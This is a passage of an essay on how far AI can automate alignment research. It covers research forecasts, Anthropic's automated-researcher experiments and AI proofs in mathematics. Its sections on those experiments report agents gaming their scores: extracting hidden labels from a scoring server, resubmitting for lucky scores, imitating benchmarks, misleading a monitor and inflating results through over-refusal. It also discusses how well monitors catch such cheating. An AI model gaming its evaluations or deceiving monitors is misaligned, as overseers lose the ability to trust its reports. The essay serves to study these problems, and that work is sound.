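With a multiplier of 20, both orders succeed easily, and ten people working on conceptual problems first would finish only about a month sooner. With no help from AI, both orders fail. If the other numbers stay fixed, doing conceptual work first succeeds once the multiplier reaches about 1.7, and doing empirical work first succeeds once it reaches about 3.2. The order therefore determines whether the work succeeds only if AI is somewhat, but not very, useful for conceptual work.

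That range is narrow because the researchers can't finish the conceptual work before automation. If the problem needed only 30 units of it, they could finish in the first three years and wouldn't need AI's help with theory. The order may also matter when both plans fail. If AI provides no help with theory, researchers who do the conceptual work first end up much closer to a solution, which is worth something if a partial solution makes AI safer.

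The researchers can also divide their early years. If they spend *x* of the 30 on conceptual work and the rest on empirical work, the labor remaining after automation is

(60 − *x*)/2 + (70 + *x*)/50 = 31.4 − 0.48*x*.

This is 20 or less only if *x* is at least 23.75, so they can spend up to about six early researcher-years on experiments and still succeed. If they need more empirical work than that to make the automated researchers safe to use, they must either postpone some of it, which is dangerous, or lose the time they need to finish the theory.

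The example assumes that ten people can do conceptual work ten times as fast as one, which conflicts with the argument's premise that the work is serial. Suppose only five people can usefully work on it at once. They complete 15 units before automation and 20 in the two years after, which leaves 25 of the 60 unfinished. Moving the other five to theory wouldn't help, so they might as well do experiments. Long chains of dependent steps are therefore a reason to start early but with fewer people.

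### A forecast of what AI will speed up first

The result of the example depends on how much AI helps with each kind of research. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, written around the start of 2026, Jan Wehner, a technical governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to forecast the order in which areas of AI research would start to progress ten times as fast with AI's help. An area can reach that speed without full automation. Wehner gave no dates, and he thought his conclusions would be much the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

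He compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capability research. He rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that should be easier to speed up with AI, and took a weighted average. His own ratings came from skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. He combined them with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five-thirds the weight of theirs. The exercise took about a week, and he asked readers to treat the results lightly.

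The table gives his ratings for the safety areas with the lowest and highest averages. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. An AI *schemes* if it works against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Alignment theory | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
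| Its tasks are short | 1.0 | 2.12 | 7.62 |
| It needs engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 7.56 |
| AI can learn from many existing papers and programs | 0.2 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| Researchers get clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.62 |
| It is short of labor, not computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 7.62 |
| Scheming AI would do it little harm | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Companies have strong reasons to automate it | 0.5 | 1.88 | 5.38 |
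| **Weighted average** | | **4.04** | **5.93** |

Alignment theory ranked last of the ten areas. AI control (5.78), interpretability (5.53), and scalable oversight (4.76) fell between it and dangerous-capability evaluations. Scalable oversight develops ways for people to judge work that is too difficult for them to assess unaided. The capability areas ranged from 5.37 for better pre-training algorithms to 7.35 for agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent.

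Wehner was quite uncertain about his weights, but theory's last place doesn't depend much on them. Theory has the lowest rating of any area on task length, insight, feedback and companies' incentives. Its only high rating is 10 out of 10 on computing power, because theorists need hardly any. The weight on that factor would have to rise from 2.5 to almost 4 before theory overtook any other area.

That 10 supplies more than 70% of theory's weighted total. Without that factor, theory would average 1.6. The rating makes sense if extra labor speeds up any field that isn't limited by chips, but Wehner left out how well each area's work can be done in parallel, and named this as a weakness. If theory is serial, including parallelizability would probably widen the gap between theory and work such as dangerous-capability evaluations, at least while AI adds labor mainly through more copies.

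A reader suggested another missing factor, which is how useful mediocre work is in large quantities. Researchers studying AI control can learn from thousands of clumsy attempts to hide a back door (a secret way into a system) in a program. A pile of mediocre ideas for improving pre-training is much less useful. Wehner agreed that this matters. Alignment theory is probably closer to pre-training in this respect, because a theorist gains little from a thousand weak definitions and has to spend time rejecting them.

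The forecast supports the claim that AI will speed up theory later than other alignment research, but not the claim that the gap will be anything like 50-fold against twofold. A score of 5.93 rather than 4.04 doesn't mean that AI will speed up an area 1.5 times as much, or any particular number of years sooner. Wehner also warned that advances in AI might speed up all the areas at nearly the same time, in which case starting early on theory would gain little.

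He was more concerned about the gap between the capability areas, which averaged 6.45, and the safety areas, which averaged 5.21. He therefore expected most capability research to speed up before safety research does. This could leave people less time to use automated alignment research before much more capable systems arrive. In the example with ten researchers, doing conceptual work first leaves 17 researcher-years of labor. If faster capability research cuts the period after automation from two years to 18 months, only 15 remain, and doing conceptual work first fails too.

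Wehner suggested that people consider concentrating on conceptual thinking, new insights and threat models, and leaving engineering-heavy work to AI. But he was most enthusiastic about researchers themselves building tools to automate safety research.

### If theory became easier to check

In Wehner's model, theory would gain most from better feedback, because feedback has a large weight and theory's rating on it is so low. If that rating rose from 1.38 to 7, slightly below his rating for post-training methods, theory's average would rise from 4.04 to about 5.7. Theory would then rank third of the five safety areas, ahead of interpretability and scalable oversight. Even a much smaller improvement, to interpretability's feedback rating of 3.88, would bring theory about level with scalable oversight.

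Formalization could produce this kind of change, because a proof checker can give an AI excellent feedback once people settle on a precise definition. The work would probably also need less insight. If theory's rating on that criterion rose from 1.5 to 5, matching scalable oversight's, its overall score would be about 6.3, the highest of any safety area.

Wehner's single category of alignment theory therefore contains work that AI may take over at very different times. Proving theorems about a known definition could be among the first alignment work that AI speeds up, while choosing the definition could be among the last. Someone who joins a theory project because theory is hard to automate may find that most of the work is proofs. The better people get at formalization, the less of the remaining theory they will need to do themselves, which is what Jenner hoped for.

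## How far AI agents have automated measurable alignment research

Wehner's ratings are informed guesses about which research AI will speed up first. Anthropic has tested part of the question directly by giving teams of AI agents an alignment problem, a way to score their attempts, and several days to work. It calls these agents *automated alignment researchers* because they propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. In two 2026 experiments, the agents scored much higher than the people Anthropic compared them with. These results support the premise that AI automates checkable, parallelizable work first, but they are stronger evidence for the "checkable" part than for "parallelizable" or "first".

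### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI becomes much more capable than people, people will have to train it using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by using a weak language model in place of people. In this setup, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, the weak model labels a set of examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. At worst, the stronger model learns to repeat the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it learns the pattern behind the correct labels and ends up better than the weak model.

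In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to a team of agents. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The student model was about eight times as large as its teacher. The score, called *performance gap recovered* (PGR), compares the student with its teacher and with an identical student that learned from correct labels:

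PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 65% of the time, it has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points between the two, so its PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace but could read the others' findings and reuse their code. The agents sent their predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score.

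The agents had several advantages over the two researchers who scored 0.23, so that score doesn't show how well people could have done with similar effort. The researchers were adapting published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked ten hours a day for a week, they put in 140 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them gradually tune their methods to the test data, as the authors acknowledge. Even allowing for these advantages, going from 0.23 to nearly 1 in five days is a large improvement on what researchers had managed with existing methods.

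One of the agents' cleverer methods, which had a PGR of 0.75, compared the student model's internal representations of conversations. If two conversations had very similar representations but the teacher gave them different labels, one of the labels was probably wrong, so the method favored examples whose labels matched those of similar conversations. The researchers found a few of the agents' ideas alien but could understand all of them, and checking the ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. This is what Leike hoped for when he argued that judging research is often easier than producing it, although a numerical score makes the judging unusually easy.

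### Nine copies with the same idea

Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting a team. In one team of nine, each agent got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. The other team got no directions. To measure how widely the agents searched, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the *entropy* of the distribution, which is zero when all the agents work in one family and highest when they are spread evenly.

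Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly than agents given directions and finished with a lower score, though still almost triple the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Trammell predicted that teams made of copies of one model would have this weakness. A few vague sentences of direction from people were enough to fix much of it.

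More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas, many were variations on the same approach, and others sounded principled but didn't work. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because agents left to themselves often ran a small test of an idea before a full experiment. These last two findings come from development work that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

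### Tricks, transfer and a failed trial

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, the models had to judge whether an answer was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

In another trick, the agents extracted hidden labels from the scoring server. An agent would submit each of the two possible answers for one test example, with its other predictions unchanged, and see which scored higher. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

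The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents cheated. So someone still had to check how the agents got their scores.

The researchers tested whether the honest methods were useful elsewhere by applying two of them to the mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's own judgment before training, and the student was much worse at judging code.

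Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasizes this failure. The result is a good reason not to treat 0.97 as a measure of progress on real systems, but the trial was a fairly weak test. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely each teacher label is to be wrong, partly from the student's initial preference between the two replies. Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers tried only one simple way of measuring them. The trial shows that a method can depend on the models and data the agents used to develop it, but not how often this happens.

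### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is an unusually neat problem because a single number measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents problems closer to ordinary alignment work. For each of ten kinds of bad behavior, they chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve and asked agents to find a training method that would fix the behavior.

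Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent looked at what the others had tried, chose a method, and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data or copying answers from a more capable model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

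Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of only 30%. If a method makes no progress on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it hard to score well by fixing only the easiest part of a problem.

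The table shows the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes in a misleading disguise | 67% |
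| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth | 26% |

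For each failure, the researchers kept one extra benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method improved on the untrained model's score on all ten. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents new situations to provoke the bad behavior and rates the worst response from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. These results are stronger evidence than the April experiment provided that the agents had changed the models' behavior and not just their test scores.

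The size of the improvement is less certain. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit rating from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, it lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did about as well in the audit as the winner. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether further progress on the benchmarks stops improving the audit rating or just improves it more slowly.

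The methods also weakened some of the model's general abilities. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but with the samples they used, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by around 10 points or more in half of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version with a more cautious title, says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, a qualification missing from the original abstract.

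In another trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The training set that produced this result had only about 2,400 examples. This is more encouraging than the failed Sonnet 4 trial, but here the agents were trying to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The result also covers only the ten failures, and production training has to achieve much more.

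### How much cheating goes unnoticed?

Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to search the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and excluded the 39 (2.4%) in which the model confirmed it. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 produced a winning method.

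The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor noticed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such plans in its reasoning. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested how well AI monitors find cheating in 169 long records of AI research, including some from the weak-to-strong task. The researchers had inserted the cheating themselves in most of the records, so they knew exactly where it was. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms.

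This suggests treating 2.4% as a minimum. It doesn't mean that Chen and colleagues missed a third of the cheating, because finding the exact command is harder than noticing something suspicious in a record. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by an outside team at Arcadia Impact, describes the team's own experiments to work out how failures in automated alignment research depend on the task, the measure of success and the help that people provide.

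### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (the average was two and a half) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The team implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

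The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% across several runs.

However, the human researchers had to describe a method without running it, so they couldn't discover that a setting was wrong or that a benchmark hadn't improved, and then revise. A single unimproved benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents, by contrast, got a score after every attempt, and their reported result is the best of about 150, so it is partly due to luck. The paper therefore doesn't present this as a direct comparison.

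Judging by the winning methods for deception, the agents' advantage may have come from refining an idea that people also had. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked neutrally. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This taught the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read. A person could well have made the same refinement after watching the first version fail.

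A fairer comparison would let people run experiments for as long as the agents do. People might then outperform the agents, but they would still be expensive. The human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the computing power for training.

The researchers also tested whether human ideas could help the agents. They started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. They then tried a version closer to the April experiment, using the jailbreak problem. Some teams of five agents got five different human ideas, some shared one, and some got none. The different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

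This seems to contradict the April result, in which different starting points helped a lot. The April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals, and April's development work had suggested that specific ideas were less useful. The April finding also rests on one team of each kind, compared with seven in the jailbreak test. We therefore can't be very confident that agents need people to keep them from all trying the same thing.

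The agents in the August experiment relied heavily on human ideas. All of the teams read the same survey of human research before they started. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that researchers had published in 2023. The agents could choose among existing ideas and improve them without help, but the experiment didn't test how well they would do on a problem for which people hadn't yet supplied any ideas.

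### Was the work parallel?

Both experiments used teams of agents, but neither measured how much faster a larger team would finish. A comparison on sycophancy suggests that the agents' work was partly serial. A team whose agents could share results closed 23% of the gap in its first 150 attempts, while a team whose agents couldn't share them closed 17%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs vary by more than 6 percentage points, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, the agents were building on each other's results, as people do when they tune a training method.

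Five agents making 150 attempts go through about 30 rounds each, which is possible in two days because training takes only half an hour. The score after each round also lets an agent drop a bad idea before building much on it. The agents' success may therefore come more from short, scored steps than from running several agents at once.

Chen and colleagues note that some harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI has been working on a task for days. If each experiment took a week, 30 successive rounds would take more than half a year, and adding agents wouldn't shorten that time. More attempts can also stop helping. Twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best method with 80 hours left, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

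### Choosing what to measure

In both experiments, people decided what would count as success before the agents started. For the August experiment, they chose the ten failures, read examples from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the right behavior, and decided which side effects should disqualify a method. Chen and colleagues also ran tests that show how much depended on these choices.

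In one experiment, a team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark. Its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. But on the two other benchmarks that the main experiment would have included, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved results on their own benchmark but made almost no difference on average to the others. The agents could not have known from their scores that they were fixing only part of the problem.

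A missing check could be just as harmful. When the agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, they found a method that scored 48, compared with 22 for the eventual winner. It did this partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a test for excessive refusals, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Without that test, the agents would have presented a much less useful model as their best result.

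Anthropic's experiments therefore don't show whether agents could have made these choices themselves. Li and colleagues at Meta tested a related ability by having agents create benchmarks for AI research. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to decide what to measure, write ten tasks and a way to grade them, and revise them over ten rounds. Other models attempted the tasks, and a reviewing model looked for flaws such as leaked answers. The goal was a valid benchmark that would be difficult for current models.

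With no human direction, the agent made a benchmark that was nearly useless for telling strong models apart, because Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. The researchers also had the agent build a test of whether AI can tell if a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence description of the aim, and 66 on the version for which the researchers provided detailed instructions and selected the source material. When the agent stopped making progress on another benchmark, a person gave it three pieces of practical advice. Muse Spark scored 64 on the resulting benchmark, compared with 88 on the one from a copy of the run that continued without advice.

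These experiments were small, and the agent worked fully autonomously in only one run. It also chose its own subject in that run, so we can't attribute the whole difference to human help. Difficulty is an imperfect measure of quality, since a hard benchmark may not test anything important. Still, the agent had clear instructions to make the benchmark difficult and could see how well other models did on it, yet it made far more progress when a person told it in detail what to build.

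Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more freedom. An agent had six days to answer the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with $3,000 for model fees and further credits for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses were close to the original authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of these flaws, the agents mostly added caveats.

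Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and the gap may close. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions.

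The main agent in this study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well on the ten alignment failures. It could find good methods in hours when it had benchmarks to improve, but it failed even with six days when it had to decide for itself what evidence would answer a question. This is the best support here for the claim that AI automates checkable work first. But the two failed papers were empirical machine-learning research, not philosophy, so researchers who want work that agents can't yet do well could also find it in experiments where nobody has worked out what to measure.

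## Whether AI can also do the conceptual work

The premise that conceptual work will stay mostly human is hard to test, because nobody has a good way to measure such work. We can look at theoretical work in other fields and at alignment theorists' reports of using AI, which at first seem to conflict. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. Earlier that year, a team working on the theory of agency reported that AI was nearly useless for anything new.

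### Four kinds of research

Africa made his forecasts in March 2026 to help his team decide what to work on and what to fund. He expected AI to take over a task sooner if people can check the result easily, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, AI has plenty of similar work to learn from, and the task draws on few fields. Several of these traits are also among Wehner's seven factors. Because Africa's five traits tend to occur together, he used them to sort research into four categories.

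| Category | Example from alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for messages that an AI hides in ordinary text | AI keeps improving quickly, but perhaps later in theory than in machine learning |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people about twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months |
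| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve attention | AI takes this over last |

Mathematicians use the word "formalization" differently, for translating a proof into code that a proof checker can read. AI already does that well.

One of Africa's examples of formalization is the "persona" of a language model, the character it seems to take on in conversation. Researchers could define a persona as a state the model tends to return to, as a hidden factor that explains many of its answers, or as a cluster of similar activations. Each definition leads to different experiments. AI can suggest twenty more, but Africa thought a person would still have to decide which one captures what people are worried about. He considered this the main bottleneck in alignment research, because three of the five agendas he looked at still lacked the right precise questions.

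He therefore wanted his own team to focus on formalization and strategic judgment, and to build tools for delegating execution to AI. He advised grantmakers to fund the two middle categories and to stop funding people who mainly carry out specified work.

Africa had much better evidence for the top half of the table than for the bottom. For execution, he pointed to programming benchmarks that AI had nearly saturated. For formalization, he called the quantitative evidence thin and asked readers to tell him of any good benchmark. For strategic judgment, he relied mostly on the fact that few people claimed AI could do it, which isn't a strong reason in a field that changes every few months.

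### The forecast for mathematics

Based on benchmark results, Africa expected AI to automate well-specified mathematics and theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. The best models solved about half of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and about the same share of a difficult programming benchmark. He took this as a sign that well-specified theory was roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. On Tier 4, whose problems can take a research mathematician a week, the best score was 37.5%, up from around 10% a few months earlier.

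Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because of the revision, but this hardly matters when the model solved almost every problem.

Meanwhile, agents were still failing at open-ended machine-learning research, as the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study showed. So AI could do hard mathematics with a definite answer before it could do open-ended experimental work, which is nearly the reverse of what Africa expected. His own list of properties would have been a better guide than the benchmark scores, because a mathematics problem is about as well specified as a task can be and a computer can check the answer.

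Africa also cited an argument that theoretical computer science would be slow to automate because it is hard to verify a researcher's choice of what to abstract away. He thought that in machine learning, trial and error can partly replace the intuition behind that choice. The argument may well be right, but it concerns how people choose a mathematical model of a problem and gives no reason to expect slow progress once they have chosen one.

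### From writing out proofs to finding them

In the summer of 2025, two computer scientists spent three weeks using AI agents to write a mathematical paper that would normally have taken months. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) describes tools that could turn a high-level sketch of an argument into a rigorous proof, though people still provided the sketch.

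By August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. An early version of Astra found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each proof into Lean, a language that a proof checker can read. One result gives the largest possible volume, in any number of dimensions, of a convex shape whose center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Another disproves a conjecture about when one kind of algebraic object determines another.

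OpenAI said finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) instead read the $2,000 as the limit for each problem, and noted that OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent on problems the model failed to solve. The ten are a selection of successes, so they show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds.

In October, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximations are infeasible to compute. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture that is a simpler relative of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two quantities that people calculate from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the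 proofs show that computing the permanent of a grid with *n* rows takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) also points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither AI proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a program researchers built to attack a closely related question. Both proofs take a more direct route. This weakens the inference that a problem needs decades of slow theory-building because people have approached it that way.

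On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects a set of points with the lowest total weight. It takes time proportional to the size of the input and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. One of those researchers, Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the problem for about two years. Khanna and his coauthors wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

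In June, according to Willison's post, the mathematician Terence Tao still imagined large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work. In the spanning-tree paper, AI came up with the ideas and people tidied up. Africa classed the search for a new proof strategy as open-ended technical work, his second category, so at least in mathematics AI now does much of what he advised grantmakers to fund.

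AI has also contradicted experts' intuitions. Computer scientists use an exponent to measure how hard it is to multiply large grids of numbers. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that this exponent was 2. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. A system that could only fill in arguments people already half expected wouldn't have found this proof.

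A long chain of dependent steps also doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle for AI. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. That number measures the total work, not the longest chain within it, but nobody proves a theorem like this in independent pieces.

### Who stated the problem?

People had stated all of these problems precisely before AI solved them, and stating a problem precisely can be a large part of the work. Aaronson's research has an unusually clear example. He and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could ever have an enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. In 2009, they found a statement about polynomials that would settle it.

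AI proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Ambainis 17 years after they made it, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The conjecture is about polynomials of degree *d* whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the value varies substantially as the inputs change, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, meaning at least 1 divided by some fixed power of *d*. They also proved that if this is true, a quantum computer can't have an enormous advantage on most inputs.

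Here people supplied the statement and AI proved it. But Aaronson and Ambainis also had an advantage that alignment theorists usually lack. Their question about quantum computers was precise, because researchers had already defined how many pieces of the input a computer has to look at, so they could prove that their statement about polynomials answered it. Someone who proposes a definition of a goal starts from a vague worry about future AI systems, and can't prove that the definition captures that worry.

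Anthropic (2026) made a similar point in February about First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. It said that most research consists of finding out what the question is, so tests of AI will eventually have to cover choosing problems as well as solving them. In late November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) still described people as setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. The spanning-tree paper suggests that AI no longer always needs people to supply the strategies.

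VentureBeat's list of that month's results also includes two closer to conceptual work. AI systems helped produce a framework for combining gravity with quantum theory and a new definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. The article calls the framework a "candidate" and the definition "proposed", while it describes the Riemann hypothesis as machine-verified. Physicists will need time to decide whether the two proposals are any good.

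AI can also invent concepts in the course of a proof. Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, read OpenAI's proof on the night it appeared. Aaronson (2026) quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*, where she describes a bizarre recursive code that was neither of the two standard ones in her field. Such codes add so much redundancy to a message that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, but the new code was clearly an original idea.

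So AI can come up with concepts as well as prove things. But the new code was part of a proof, and the proof would have failed with the wrong code. A definition of agency or deception isn't tested this way, because people are supposed to use it to decide what is worth proving.

### What alignment theorists report

Theorists who use AI describe a similar division. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell reported that Lorell tries to give a language model something to do about once a day. The models worked best as an improved search engine for known facts relevant to a problem. Occasionally they could combine a few such facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they produced words that sounded relevant but didn't make sense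 together.

According to a later comment, AI had dramatically sped up the team's programming, but the models had mediocre taste in research code. A reply to a question about two newer models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, said the team was still testing them. They were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but it was too soon to say whether they could help with novel theory. The person who asked hadn't noticed much difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

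These are informal impressions from very few people, and they don't cover the models that produced the October and November results. But Lorell had good reason to want the help and kept trying to get it, so the reports are better evidence than the opinion of someone who had used a model only once.

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal agents, reports a similar experience in *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, an undated series of notes. The models do what he wants when he knows exactly what to ask for, but otherwise they produce a lot of jargon and get nowhere. They criticize his ideas in the areas he knows well, but elsewhere they tell him that his low-effort guesses are brilliant. He compares the current models to a distracted, egotistical professor who answers a vague question with a wall of impressive mathematics. Six months earlier, he had thought of the models as clever undergraduates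 trying to get a good grade.

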